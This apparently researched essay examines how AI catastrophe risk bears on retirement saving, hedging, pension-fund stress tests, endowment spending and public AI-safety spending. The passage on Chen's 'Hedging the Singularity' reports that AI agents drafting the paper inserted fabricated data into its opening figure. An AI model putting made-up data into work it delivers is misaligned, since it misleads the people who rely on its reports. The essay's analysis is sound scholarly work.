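People who expect drastic change within ten years may worry about locking money away until they are 60. American workplace retirement accounts, known as 401(k)s, and individual retirement accounts (IRAs) generally carry a 10% penalty on taxable withdrawals before age 59½. Some people in online discussions of AI therefore keep all their savings in ordinary investment accounts. They may want the money sooner to live on after losing a job, or to donate to work that might prevent a catastrophe.

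The penalty is smaller than it looks because retirement accounts also save tax. Suppose a worker with a 24% income tax rate has $10,000 of pay to invest, and the investment doubles in value.

- In an ordinary account, the worker pays tax first and invests $7,600, which grows to $15,200. After a 15% tax on the gain, they have $14,060.
- In a traditional 401(k), the worker invests the full $10,000, which grows to $20,000. After age 59½ they pay 24% tax and keep $15,200. If they withdraw early, they pay 34% and keep $13,200.

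The retirement account leaves this worker with $860 less than the ordinary account if they need the money early, and $1,140 more if they don't. If money is equally useful to them in both cases, the retirement account is the better choice unless the chance of needing the money early is above 57%. If an employer adds 50 cents for every dollar the worker contributes, the worker keeps $19,800 even after an early withdrawal, far more than the ordinary account provides.

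Losing a job might make early withdrawal cheaper. A worker with little other income might pay 12% tax plus the 10% penalty, and keep $15,600 of a $20,000 withdrawal. American bankruptcy law also protects retirement accounts better than ordinary savings, and means tests for public help often exclude retirement accounts. These two protections would matter most in a survivable disaster.

In a Roth account, savers pay income tax before they contribute and nothing on withdrawals in retirement. If they take the gains out early, they usually pay income tax and an early-withdrawal penalty. For high earners, these can total 47% at federal rates, compared with a top federal rate of 23.8% on long-term gains in an ordinary account. A high earner who expects AI shares to rise tenfold and wants to spend the money at 45 therefore has a good reason not to put everything in a Roth account.

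The choice between accounts depends mainly on how likely the saver is to be alive and want the money before age 59½. Extinction itself hardly affects the choice, since it would make all the accounts equally worthless.

Another argument for pausing retirement contributions is that the decision is reversible, since someone who stops for five or ten years will learn a lot about AI in that time and can start again if the danger passes. An anecdote attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman describes RAND researchers who stopped saving for retirement in the 1940s or 1950s because they expected nuclear war. They were highly educated and could probably have kept earning well into old age, so the mistake need not have ruined them.

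The comparison doesn't hold if AI takes over skilled work. The researchers could make up for lost savings by working longer, but someone who stops saving because of AI may not be able to. A pause in saving is easiest to make up for if AI turns out to be less capable than expected, and hardest if it causes mass unemployment, when savings would be most useful.

People can also respond to AI risk without giving up saving. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one forum member compares the prospect of AI catastrophe to a terminal diagnosis, but reports still saving for retirement while spending more freely on quality of life.

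### Betting on a crash

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that people who predict an AI catastrophe should bet against the stock market in some way, and that their failure to do so suggests they do not fully believe their prediction.

An investor can bet against shares by selling them short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back more cheaply. The investor can also buy a put option, which is the right to sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen calls for buying puts. He dismisses investments that gain when shares rise as "easy bets", because they offer a normal return for their risk even to someone who is completely wrong about AI. He tells people who say that markets are bad at pricing long-term risks that this is a further reason to buy puts.

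A put option pays nobody after extinction. Suppose one costs £2 and pays £50 if shares crash before it expires. A buyer who thinks there is a 3% chance of such a crash expects to receive £1.50. If they also think there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone without any crash beforehand, the put is worth no more to them. The only probability that matters is the chance of a crash that leaves people alive, markets open and time to spend the money.

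Cowen's argument is stronger for people who expect the danger to become visible gradually, because share prices could fall at the first serious disaster, long before any extinction. If the buyer's consumption would also halve in the crash, each pound would be worth twice as much to them. An expected payoff of £1.50 would then be worth as much to them as £3 in ordinary times, which is more than the put costs. Someone like Kirsch, who worries about a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, has a better reason to consider puts than someone who expects sudden extinction.

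Even then, someone who expects the crash within 20 years but cannot say when has to keep buying new puts as the old ones expire. If the puts cost 2% of the portfolio each year, 20 years without a crash would use up a third of it. Short-selling is riskier because the possible loss has no limit. If someone shorts £10,000 of AI shares and the price triples, they have lost £20,000, and their broker may force them to close the position before the crash they predicted.

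Many people who worry about AI expect share prices to rise before any catastrophe. An AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably make its developers a lot of money beforehand. An essay reproduced in *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) presents this view as the main alternative to Cowen's. The newsletter Slow Boring reports that people worried about AI safety have mostly given optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia shares and options that profit from a sharp rise in the market.

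Cowen is right that such purchases are weak evidence that their owners believe in extinction, since people who expect only a boom would make them too. But refusing to buy puts is equally weak evidence against someone's belief in a boom followed by sudden extinction, because the puts would lose money during the boom and be worthless afterwards. Cowen is reluctant to hold a position that profits on balance when an asset falls, so his advice is closer to insuring a portfolio than to betting everything on a crash.

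Borrowing seems a more natural bet on extinction, since the borrower gets the money first. In the model, someone with a later income of 40 and a survival probability below 40% would like to borrow. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, in *What does it do to your daily life*, Soares and Yudkowsky reply that no bank would lend to people who planned to spend all the money and expected to be dead before repaying it. They also refuse to invent a business plan to get a loan.

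A private bet has the same weakness. A sceptic could pay a pessimist £1,000 now in return for £2,000 in ten years if humanity still exists. The sceptic would want assurance that the pessimist will be able to pay. But if the pessimist sets aside enough to do so, they have no extra money to enjoy before the catastrophe they expect.

### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

Gleave has bought shares in the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius, the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix, and a fund of semiconductor companies. About half of his portfolio remains in diversified global index funds. According to Ημέρα, he reasons that if AI matters less than he expects, his AI investments will lose money but he will have many more years of wages to make up the loss.

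This is a hedge, an investment that pays off when something else goes wrong. In the next example, someone who has saved 30 can hold all of it in ordinary shares, which keep their value, or move half into AI shares. The table shows what they can spend later.

| Future | Later wages | All in ordinary shares | Half in AI shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI takes the job and AI shares triple | 10 | 40 | 70 |
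| AI disappoints and AI shares halve | 40 | 70 | 62.5 |
| AI takes the job but AI shares halve | 10 | 40 | 32.5 |

The hedge greatly narrows the gap between the saver's outcomes in the first two futures, costing a little when their wages are safe and adding a lot when they are not. With logarithmic utility, the hedge is worthwhile on average if the first future is at least 17% likely and the second is the only alternative. The threshold rises to 27% if the third is the only alternative. Both thresholds depend on how much AI shares rise and fall, which nobody knows in advance.

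*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) presents a model in which this motive affects the whole stock market. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, but AI agents generated everything in the paper except the preface and an appendix that Chen describes as mostly human-written. In the model, a "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI productivity with a small chance of happening each year. It raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so that household's consumption falls by a quarter.

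AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the first singularity and 32% afterwards. Their dividends rise to 3.2 times their earlier level, while those of other companies rise to 1.2 times. The household is also poorer by then and, with the model's risk aversion of 4, values each extra unit of consumption about three times as highly. Investors know this in advance, so they will pay more for AI shares. The table gives the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend.

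| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If the annual chance of a singularity is 1% and there is no extinction risk, AI shares cost twice as much as other shares per unit of dividend. Extinction risk reduces this premium, because AI shares are a hedge that pays off only if people survive.

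The paper needs careful reading because Chen had AI agents draft, test and correct it in a loop, then fixed a handful of errors by hand. A later check caught fabricated data that the agents had put in the opening figure. Chen warns in the preface that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as written unless extinction risk is left out. The share prices in the table do not depend on that proposition, and the paper's formula reproduces the figure of 13.3.

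It is unclear whether real investors buy AI shares for this reason. The paper's main evidence is that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. That would also happen if investors simply expected AI companies to earn more, or had become too optimistic. The model's multiples are also far below those of actual American shares, so only the comparison between the two kinds of share is informative.

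### When the hedge fails

In the third future in the wages example, the saver loses both the job and part of the investment. The simplest way this could happen is that AI shares were too expensive to begin with. If investors have already paid for ten years of spectacular growth, AI companies can grow quickly and replace many workers, and their shares can still fall. Shares could also fall if competition passes most of the gains to customers. Chen's model also implies that buyers pay for the insurance AI shares provide, because demand for the hedge raises its price and lowers its average return. The hedge therefore suits people whose jobs are unusually exposed to AI better than people whose jobs are safe.

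The gains might also go to companies that ordinary savers cannot invest in. In Chen's model, founders and early investors hold much of the valuable AI capital privately, and some of it will belong to companies that do not exist yet, so public AI shares provide only partial protection. If households could buy the private stakes too, most of the premium on public AI shares would disappear.

A government or a new power could also take the gains away. Chen considers a tax on AI owners that pays for transfers to everyone else. In Chen's most extreme case, output rises tenfold, but an ordinary household's consumption would halve without transfers. A 30% tax on AI owners raises that household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even though more than a quarter of the revenue goes to administration and waste. The household would then have little need for AI shares. A saver would do worse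 under a government that taxed or seized small shareholdings without paying generous transfers. Shares would also be worthless to someone living under an AI that did not recognise human property.

Concentration makes all of these risks more serious. Gleave's AI holdings are spread over several companies and a fund, but they all depend heavily on spending on chips and data centres, so a fall in that spending could hurt every one of them. Someone who holds a broad American index fund already has a considerable stake in AI through the S&P 500's largest companies, so they may have less need to add more.

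The hedge works worst for AI industry employees who are paid partly in shares. If their company fails, they could lose their salaries and their savings in the same month, and more AI shares would add to the loss. The hedge works better for a translator or a programmer outside the industry, because the success of AI threatens their wages.

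## What pension funds, insurers and endowments can do

A pension fund is solvent if its investments and expected contributions are worth at least as much as the pensions it has promised. Extinction would make the investments worthless, but it would leave nobody to pay, so the fund would have no shortfall. The same goes for an insurer that has sold annuities. Extra reserves against extinction would therefore protect no one. The risks that matter to trustees are that members survive but the fund's investments lose their value, or that members live much longer than planned.

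### One fund in seven futures

An imaginary pension fund has members who have all just retired. It owes them £6.1 million a year in total, rising with inflation, for 20 years. At a real interest rate of 2%, those promises are worth £100 million today. The fund holds £60 million of shares and £40 million of inflation-linked government bonds that pay out on the same schedule as the pensions. The employer has also agreed to contribute £10 million. The table shows how different scenarios would affect the fund, in £ millions.

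| Future | Assets | Liabilities | Surplus or shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's assumptions hold | 110 | 100 | +10 |
| Shares fall 53% and the real rate falls to 1% | 82 | 110 | −28 |
| The employer stops contributing | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The real rate rises to 4% | 103 | 83 | +20 |
| Pensioners live ten years longer | 110 | 137 | −27 |
| No contributions, a 4% real rate and longer lives | 93 | 106 | −13 |
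| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the crash, lower interest rates add £4 million to the value of the bonds but £10 million to the value of the pensions, because the fund's bonds are worth far less than the pensions it owes. Higher rates have the opposite effect and leave this fund better off. Since economists disagree about whether AI will raise or lower real rates, trustees should test both.

Inflation does little harm here because the bonds rise in value with prices. If the fund held ordinary bonds and prices rose 20% more than expected, its £40 million of bonds would buy only what £33 million buys today, while the pensions would still rise fully with prices.

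Job losses matter more to pension schemes that still have working members. When an employer replaces staff with AI, it stops contributing for them, but they also stop earning new pensions. The scheme is harmed if it loses payments meant to fill an existing deficit, or if the employer goes bankrupt. Public schemes that pay current pensions from contributions on current wages are more exposed. If the wages subject to US Social Security tax fell by 10%, the program's payroll tax income would immediately fall by 10%, while the pensions due that year would hardly change.

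### What longer lives would cost

At a real interest rate r, a pension of £1 a year for n years costs (1 − (1 + r)^−n)/r today. At 2%, that is £16.35 for 20 years and £22.40 for 30, so ten more years of life raise the cost by 37%. The increase is 27% at a real rate of 4% and 43% at 1%.

The consultancy WTW (2025) applies this reasoning to AI, starting from a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could deliver a century of medical progress in a decade. Under standard projections, remaining life expectancy at 65 rises from about 23 years to about 30 over the next century. If that rise happened in ten years, the liabilities of a typical British pension scheme could grow by about 25%. WTW thinks a smaller gain is more likely. Its examples, which include better cancer vaccines and healthier habits, add just under three years of life in total, and it estimates that such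 gains would raise liabilities by around 10%. It also notes that AI could shorten lives, for instance through job losses.

These figures roughly agree with an older rule of thumb. In *An end to the beginning*, Woolner assumes that each extra year of life adds 3% to liabilities. By this rule, life expectancy would have to rise by ten years within twelve months to hurt schemes as much as the 2008 financial crisis did. Woolner considers such a rise infinitely less likely than another crisis of that kind.

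Some actuaries now take jumps of that size seriously. *Longevity Bulletin Issue 18* (2026), from Britain's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, includes an article by the biologist Richard Faragher and the pensions specialist Guy Coughlan on drugs that slow ageing itself. In one of their scenarios, a drug combination similar to one recently tested in mice adds 11.7 years to the lives of people who start taking it at 65. Faragher and Coughlan estimate that most insurers that sell annuities could face costs greater than all the capital they hold. Many insurers pass this risk on to reinsurers, but the reinsurers might fail too, unless they saved enough on life insurance claims. The scenario does not involve AI, and roughly 90% of clinical trials fail. AI would matter if it made such a drug more likely or brought it sooner.

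This kind of shock would at least give a fund time to respond. The £27 million shortfall in the table would appear in the accounts as soon as the trustees accepted the new life expectancy, but the fund would not have to pay any of the extra pensions for 20 years. A share crash is harder to manage because the fund may have to sell shares at low prices to pay next month's pensions.

According to Professional Paraplanner's *Health innovations could trigger longevity challenge for DB schemes* (2026), 88% of trustees of British schemes that promise a set pension had not assessed how uncertainty about weight-loss treatments could affect their liabilities. The figure comes from Standard Life, which sells retirement products and so benefits if trustees worry.

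### Norway's AI stress test

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which is worth about $2.4 trillion and pays for roughly a quarter of the government's budget. NBIM's *Stress testing* describes a scenario called "AI correction", in which heavy spending on AI fails to raise productivity. NBIM turns this written story into changes in dividend growth, inflation expectations, real interest rates and the extra returns investors demand for holding shares and long bonds. It then estimates how much each change would affect the value of each type of asset. In this scenario, the portfolio held at the end of 2025 would lose 35% of its value, or about 7.4 trillion kroner, with shares falling 53% and bonds gaining 10%. A rerun of the 2008 crisis would reduce its value by about 30%.

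The result depends heavily on the scenario NBIM chooses. In an earlier version, shares fell by only 29%, according to AsianInvestor's *World’s largest SWF maintains tech stance despite DeepSeek AI shock*. An expert quoted by the German broadcaster DW puts the whole fund's loss at about 18%, probably from the same earlier test. NBIM says it made the scenario more severe because the AI build-out had intensified. Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) reports that by early November 2026 the fund had lost about 8% in a little over four months, mainly because of American shares. That is less than a quarter of the loss in the more severe scenario.

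NBIM's test covers only a future in which AI disappoints. None of its four scenarios has AI succeeding so well that wages collapse, or causing a disaster that shuts down payment systems. NBIM chooses scenarios by both probability and severity, and says it leaves out some that would be catastrophic but are very unlikely. A test of asset prices loses nothing by excluding extinction, but it is weaker without disasters that people would survive.

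Nicolai Tangen, the fund's chief executive, has publicly warned of larger losses than the test covers. Digi.no's *Tangen* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he asked Norwegians to prepare for a steep fall in the fund's value or, at worst, its complete loss. He noted that shares fell by 80% in the crash that began in 1929. Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF* adds his warning that markets could take a decade to recover from a depression, while tax revenue fell and unemployment costs rose. The government would then be tempted to overspend from a shrinking fund.

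### Planning tools, and which of them need probabilities

Trustees can build a scenario set, like the table for the imaginary fund, without calculating probabilities. They describe a few futures and work out assets and liabilities in each, although how probable they think a future is still influences whether they include it. A set that deals properly with AI would have at least one future in which AI disappoints, one in which it succeeds but employers stop contributing, and one in which it causes a disaster that most members survive. "Expected shortfall", which NBIM also calculates, does need probabilities because it is the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. NBIM takes them from market data since 2007, a period with no AI disaster.

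A reverse stress test starts from failure and works backwards to what could cause it. Suppose the imaginary fund would have to cut pensions if its assets fell below 80% of its liabilities. If real rates stayed at 2%, a 50% fall in share prices would force a cut, and members living ten years longer would almost force one. A 25% fall in share prices would also force a cut if members lived about five years longer. If the employer stopped contributing as well, the same 25% fall would force a cut if members lived only about a year and a half longer.

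The trustees then ask what could cause these things to happen together. AI could make the employer's business obsolete and improve medicine in the same decade that overpriced AI shares fell. An analyst who treated the three as unrelated would underestimate the danger. Trustees can use the test to find such combinations without estimating probabilities, but they need at least a rough idea of how likely a combination is before paying to guard against it.

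A fund can also fail by being unable to pay its members next month. A cyberattack that destroyed its membership records would stop those payments even if every investment kept its value. Offline copies of the records cost little, so trustees can justify keeping them without a precise estimate of how likely an attack is.

Trustees can stage their decisions by committing to a first step now and setting dates and triggers for the next one. The imaginary fund could review its plan every three years, and sooner if a drug slowed ageing in a large human trial or the employer cut a quarter of its staff. Trustees can set such triggers without estimating probabilities, but waiting is sensible only if they can still act at a reasonable price after a trigger is met.

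Insurance against longer lives may fail that condition. Insurers' life-expectancy assumptions hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the consultancy LCP warns in Pensions Age's *Pension schemes set to face life expectancy ‘inflexion point’* that prices could rise if those assumptions rise. Suppose the imaginary fund could pay £4 million today for a policy that covers the £37 million cost of ten extra years. On average, the policy is worth buying if those ten years are at least 11% likely, or at least 22% likely if the insurer could pay only half the claim. After a successful trial, no insurer would sell the policy for close to £4 million.

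Keeping options open means holding assets that the fund can sell and avoiding contracts it cannot leave. After the crash shown in the table, the fund could pay pensions from its bonds for about seven years without selling any shares, which is not long enough to last through the lost decade Tangen describes. To cover ten years, it would have to move about £15 million from shares into bonds before the crash. If shares return three percentage points a year more than bonds, the move would cost about £450,000 a year in lost returns. To decide whether that is worth paying, the fund would need to either estimate how likely such a decade is or compare the regrets it could face from moving the money and from leaving it in shares.

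### What advisers recommend

Consultants and asset managers have begun to publish advice on AI, and they sell the services they recommend. Hymans Robertson's *Artificial intelligence, real risks* (2026) tells pension schemes and charities to question their investment managers, hold some assets that would do well if AI disappoints, and test their portfolios in different economic conditions. It then offers to help with the questions and the tests. Loss of control appears once, in a list of social risks that also includes bias and disinformation. Hymans Robertson says it has so far seen no effect of AI on the value schemes place on their liabilities. That statement is more believable because it goes against the firm's commercial interest.

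In *The next systemic risk?*, an article for LCP, Thakar sorts AI risks by what an investor can do about them. Diversification and engagement can reduce the risks of a single company's use of AI, and sensible asset allocation can reduce risks to the whole market. Systemic risks, which could destabilise or even bring down the financial system, are much harder to manage. Thakar mentions that some experts fear AI could threaten humanity's existence but calls such scenarios speculative. Thakar recommends putting AI on the risk register, questioning managers, making AI a priority in dealings with companies, getting training and working with other investors. Trustees could do most of this quickly, but none of it would change how much the fund could pay out after a crash.

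AllianceBernstein's emphasis on governance in a 100-year portfolio fits well with making decisions in stages, but a well-governed fund would still have to decide how many bonds to hold.

*Shaping the future under uncertainty* (IFoA, 2026), a response by British actuaries to the Green Book review, calls for scenario analysis, stress tests and attention to resilience when governments assess projects that could transform society. It also welcomes separate treatment for projects that protect people in a crisis. It does not discuss an AI catastrophe.

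### How fast an endowment should spend

An endowment has no fixed pensions to pay, so human extinction would affect it differently from a pension fund. Any money it had not spent by then would never do any good, which is a reason to spend sooner.

Suppose the good done by spending x in a year is the logarithm of x, and the endowment discounts the future at its pure time preference δ plus an annual hazard h. The best plan makes the last pound equally useful in every year, after allowing for the real return r that an unspent pound earns. This means that spending grows at a rate of r − δ − h. For such a plan to use exactly the money available, the endowment has to spend a constant share of its wealth each year:

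spending rate = δ + h.

With logarithmic utility, the rate of return doesn't change how much an endowment would spend today, because a higher return makes waiting more attractive but lets the endowment afford more now, and the two effects are equal. An endowment of £1 billion with a time preference of 1% would spend £10 million this year if there were no hazard and £20 million if the hazard were 1% a year. It would spend only £11 million at a hazard of 0.1% a year, or about 10% over the century, which is the top of the planning range for AI. Spending would also start at about £11 million if that 10% risk all fell in the first 20 years.

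The general formula comes from Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*. With the hazard added, it is

spending rate = (δ + h + (η − 1)r)/η,

where η measures how fast extra spending loses value. If η is 2, a 1% hazard adds only half a point to the spending rate.

American law requires charitable foundations to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. With logarithmic utility and a time preference of 1%, that rate would be right only if the hazard were 4% a year, which implies a 98% chance of catastrophe within a century. If η is 2 and the real return is 7%, the best rate is 4% without any hazard, and a hazard of 2% a year is enough to justify 5%. Under either set of assumptions, a foundation that pays out the legal minimum spends faster than a hazard of 0.1% a year would justify.

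The hazard should also include other ways of losing the money's future benefits, such as confiscation or later trustees abandoning the endowment's purpose. Abundance would have a similar effect if it solved the problem the endowment exists to address. The chance of a survivable disaster, however, is a reason to hold money back, because a charity that feeds people could do far more good in a famine than in an ordinary year.

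### The case for patient giving

In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, the economist Philip Trammell (2020) argues that donors who care about the future as much as the present should, in most circumstances, invest most of their money and give it away later. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) explain in *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* that the funds would grow and later trustees would know more about what works.

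Trammell's 2024 paper adds a reason that depends on other donors. Two funders support the same cause and differ only in how patient they are. In the simplest equilibrium, the impatient funder spends everything first and the patient one spends nothing until that money has gone. With logarithmic utility, the patient funder's wait is

t = ln(1 + (B₁δ₁/B₂δ₂) × e^(δ₂/δ₁ − 1))/δ₁,

where B₁ and δ₁ are the impatient funder's budget and discount rate, and B₂ and δ₂ are the patient funder's.

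Suppose impatient donors hold nine-tenths of the money for a cause and discount at 3% a year, while a patient foundation holds the rest and discounts at 1%. The foundation would wait 90 years before spending anything. Adding an annual extinction hazard of 0.1% to both discount rates shortens the wait to 86 years, and adding 1% shortens it to 62. With the 1% hazard, there is only a 54% chance that anybody will still be alive when the foundation starts to spend. A plausible AI hazard therefore weakens the case for patience but does not overturn it.

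Trammell also finds that as such a foundation's share of the total money shrinks towards zero, a legal minimum on spending becomes almost as bad for it, by its own standards, as losing everything. By Trammell's formula for a foundation that is the only funder of its cause, having to spend 5% a year when it would prefer 1% is as bad as losing 91% of its money. With a 1% annual hazard, the figure falls to 44%, because the foundation would want to spend faster anyway.

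All of this assumes that the money lasts and grows. The online discussion *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* describes the estate of Wellington R. Burt, which American trustees managed for almost a century. Adjusted for inflation, its value fell from about $400 million to about $100 million, despite one of the greatest economic expansions in history and without any scandal or confiscation. A foundation that plans to wait 90 years is relying on several generations of trustees to do much better, although one badly run trust does not show how often such losses happen.

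### What trustees owe their members

Trustees and others who manage money for beneficiaries have a fiduciary duty, which broadly means they must act with care and in the beneficiaries' interests. Courts generally judge them on whether their decisions were reasonable given what they knew, not on how events turned out. Trustees therefore don't have to settle whether the chance of an existential catastrophe is 0.4% or 10%, but they do need to consider risks that could affect what they can pay, take suitable advice and record their reasons.

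This duty applies most clearly to survivable outcomes. Trustees would find it hard to defend never having asked what a 50% fall in share prices would do to their fund, whatever they thought about AI. Extinction gives them no comparable reason to act, because planning as usual would leave no one short of a pension if everyone died, while running down the fund in expectation of extinction would leave members without pensions if they lived.

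Trustees also need the power to act. iG's *Maior fundo soberano do mundo alerta contra bolha da IA* (2026) reports that Norway's government does not let NBIM take large defensive positions or hold much cash. Karin Thorburn, a finance professor who sat on a government panel about risks to the fund, calls this wise because anyone who bets against the market will be wrong about half the time. Realtid's *Oljefonden på hal is* quotes Tangen as saying the fund has no strong view on whether AI shares are in a bubble. A manager with such a mandate can warn about the danger, as Tangen has, but only the government can decide to hold fewer shares.

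Thorburn gives a good reason not to try to predict a crash, but that doesn't settle how much risk a fund should take. Spreading money across companies and countries offers little protection when one event hits all of them. Trustees can still hold fewer shares, build up reserves, or agree in advance how employers and members would share a loss. They can do any of these without claiming to know better than the market, because the right amount of risk depends on how badly the fund's members would suffer if it ran short.

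Trustees must also treat older and younger members fairly. The possibility that a catastrophe could come before younger members retire does not justify paying today's pensioners more. Extinction would end everyone's pension at once, leaving no spare money to share out, and in every future where the younger members survive, they would need the full amount.

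## Spending to lower the risk

Trustees can prepare a fund for disasters that its members survive, but not for extinction. Insurance moves money from people who escaped a loss to people who suffered it, and extinction leaves nobody in either group. Spending can therefore help only by making extinction less likely.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones concedes that nobody has shown 4% to be the right response to Covid, so he also uses the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000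 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

In the model, people divide their income between consumption c and safety spending x. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. If humanity survives the danger period, which lasts ten years in the central case, people enjoy the rest of their lives, with a value of V. The best amount of spending satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V,

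where β discounts the future. The left side is the wellbeing people lose by consuming one unit less. The right side is the fall in the probability of extinction that this unit buys, multiplied by the value of the lives it might save. The central case counts only people now alive.

Jones also gives an approximate solution:

share of GDP to spend ≈ willingness to pay − 1/(ξT).

A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times an American's yearly consumption. Jones reduces this to about 120 because of discounting and because a 40-year-old will have only 30 years left, instead of 40, when the danger arrives. If the risk is 1% and spending could remove at most half of it, people would be willing to pay 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 60% of a year's GDP.

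The second term accounts for how effective the spending is. T is the length of the danger period in years, and ξ is the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. With T at 10 and ξ at one half, the term is 20%, which leaves 40% of GDP. The approximation breaks down at such high levels of spending, and the exact answer is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years.

Optimal spending falls to 8.3% if either the risk or the value of life is halved, and to 5.9% if spending could remove at most a fifth of the risk. It falls to 7.2% if the spending is much less effective. It also falls, to 12.5%, if the spending is much more effective, because less is needed. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises it to 29.5%.

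Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk (from 0% to 2%), the effectiveness of spending and the other inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, the source of the "above 8%" that Leigh quotes in the Australian Treasury lecture. The best amount was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. By Jones's approximation, it is zero whenever ξ × T × willingness to pay is below 1. The central values give a product of 3, so dividing the risk, the avoidable share or the effectiveness by five would reduce the best amount to zero.

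### Counting all ten years of the cost

These results look too high. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that in the central case, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person but costs $85,000. People who cared only about themselves should refuse that trade, yet in the model they spend more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

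The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. People in the model pay for ten years, but the formula compares the value of their lives with one year's consumption, so it includes only about a tenth of the cost. The table shows how the results change when the formula includes the whole cost, with Jones's other central values unchanged. Jones published the first three figures in the middle column, and the last two apply his formula to higher risks.

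| Risk over the next ten years | Best yearly spending in Jones's model | Best yearly spending if all ten years' cost counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, spending is worthwhile for people now alive only if the risk over the decade is above about 2.4%. If they also count one future generation, a 1% risk justifies spending just under 3% of GDP.

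A break-even calculation avoids most of the model's assumptions. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500, which is worth paying if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of the risk if the risk is 1%, but less than a fiftieth if it is 5%. In his slides, Jones calls spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, straightforward to justify. One year of that would cost about $300 per person and would have to lower the risk by 0.003 percentage points to break even. This is much easier to justify than spending 15.8% of GDP, and the argument doesn't depend on Weitzman's dismal theorem or on the value of future generations.

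### When people would rather not build it

Jones takes it for granted that somebody will develop advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner ask whether a planner acting for all of humanity would want that. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if AI never takes over the main decisions. If it does take over, there is a probability p that everyone dies at once, and otherwise consumption grows much faster, for example by 30% a year. The planner prefers a future without the technology when p is above

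1 − (welfare without AI takeover ÷ welfare with a safe takeover).

The answer depends mostly on η, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. The middle column of the next table gives the highest risk the planner would accept with 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%.

| η | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | If people today consumed 100 times the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
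| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

(One sentence in the paper gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, but the paper's own table has the higher figure.)

When η is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make a life. Someone already close to the ceiling would gain little from explosive growth but would lose everything in an extinction. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life is no better than death, which puts them extremely close to the ceiling. The last column shows the results recalculated with a multiple of 100. The planner is still cautious when η is 2, but would accept hundreds of times more risk than in the published result.

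The planner discounts the future, so later extinction is easier to accept. With η at 1.5, the planner would accept even certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. Many people would see that as a reason to distrust the 3% discount rate.

Growiec and Prettner's model also leaves out longer lives. In an earlier model that Jones summarises in the slides, people with η at 2 or 3 would accept a risk of at most 2% for growth of 10% a year. If AI also halved death rates, even people with η at 3 would accept a risk of about 25%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, which is also why Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery supports building superintelligence at such high risks.

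No such planner exists, whichever figure is right. Growiec and Prettner expect a few company heads and political leaders to decide, and think those people are probably far more willing to take risks than the average person.

### Several catastrophes at once

A government that spends money on AI safety also has to consider pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that a government can make the wrong choice if it judges each threat separately, even if it gets every cost and benefit right.

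Suppose society would give up 30% of its consumption to prevent either of two disasters, and preventing each one costs 25%. Both projects pass an ordinary cost–benefit test. But preventing the first disaster also rules out the worst futures, in which both happen. With η at 2, people who have already paid for the first project would give up only about 23% of their remaining consumption to prevent the second, less than it costs. The government should therefore prevent one disaster and accept the risk of the other. The interaction would hardly matter if both projects were small, but Jones's figures are large enough to make it important.

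Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) note in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this kind of analysis treats a catastrophe as a proportional cut in consumption. Extinction risks interact in the opposite way. If AI and an engineered pandemic each had an independent 10% chance of killing everyone, removing the AI risk alone would raise the chance of survival from 81% to 90%. If the pandemic risk were already gone, removing the AI risk would raise it from 90% to 100%. Protection against one cause of extinction is therefore worth slightly more when people are also safe from the others, although efforts to reduce the two risks still compete for the same money.

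### Growth that raises the risk and later lowers it

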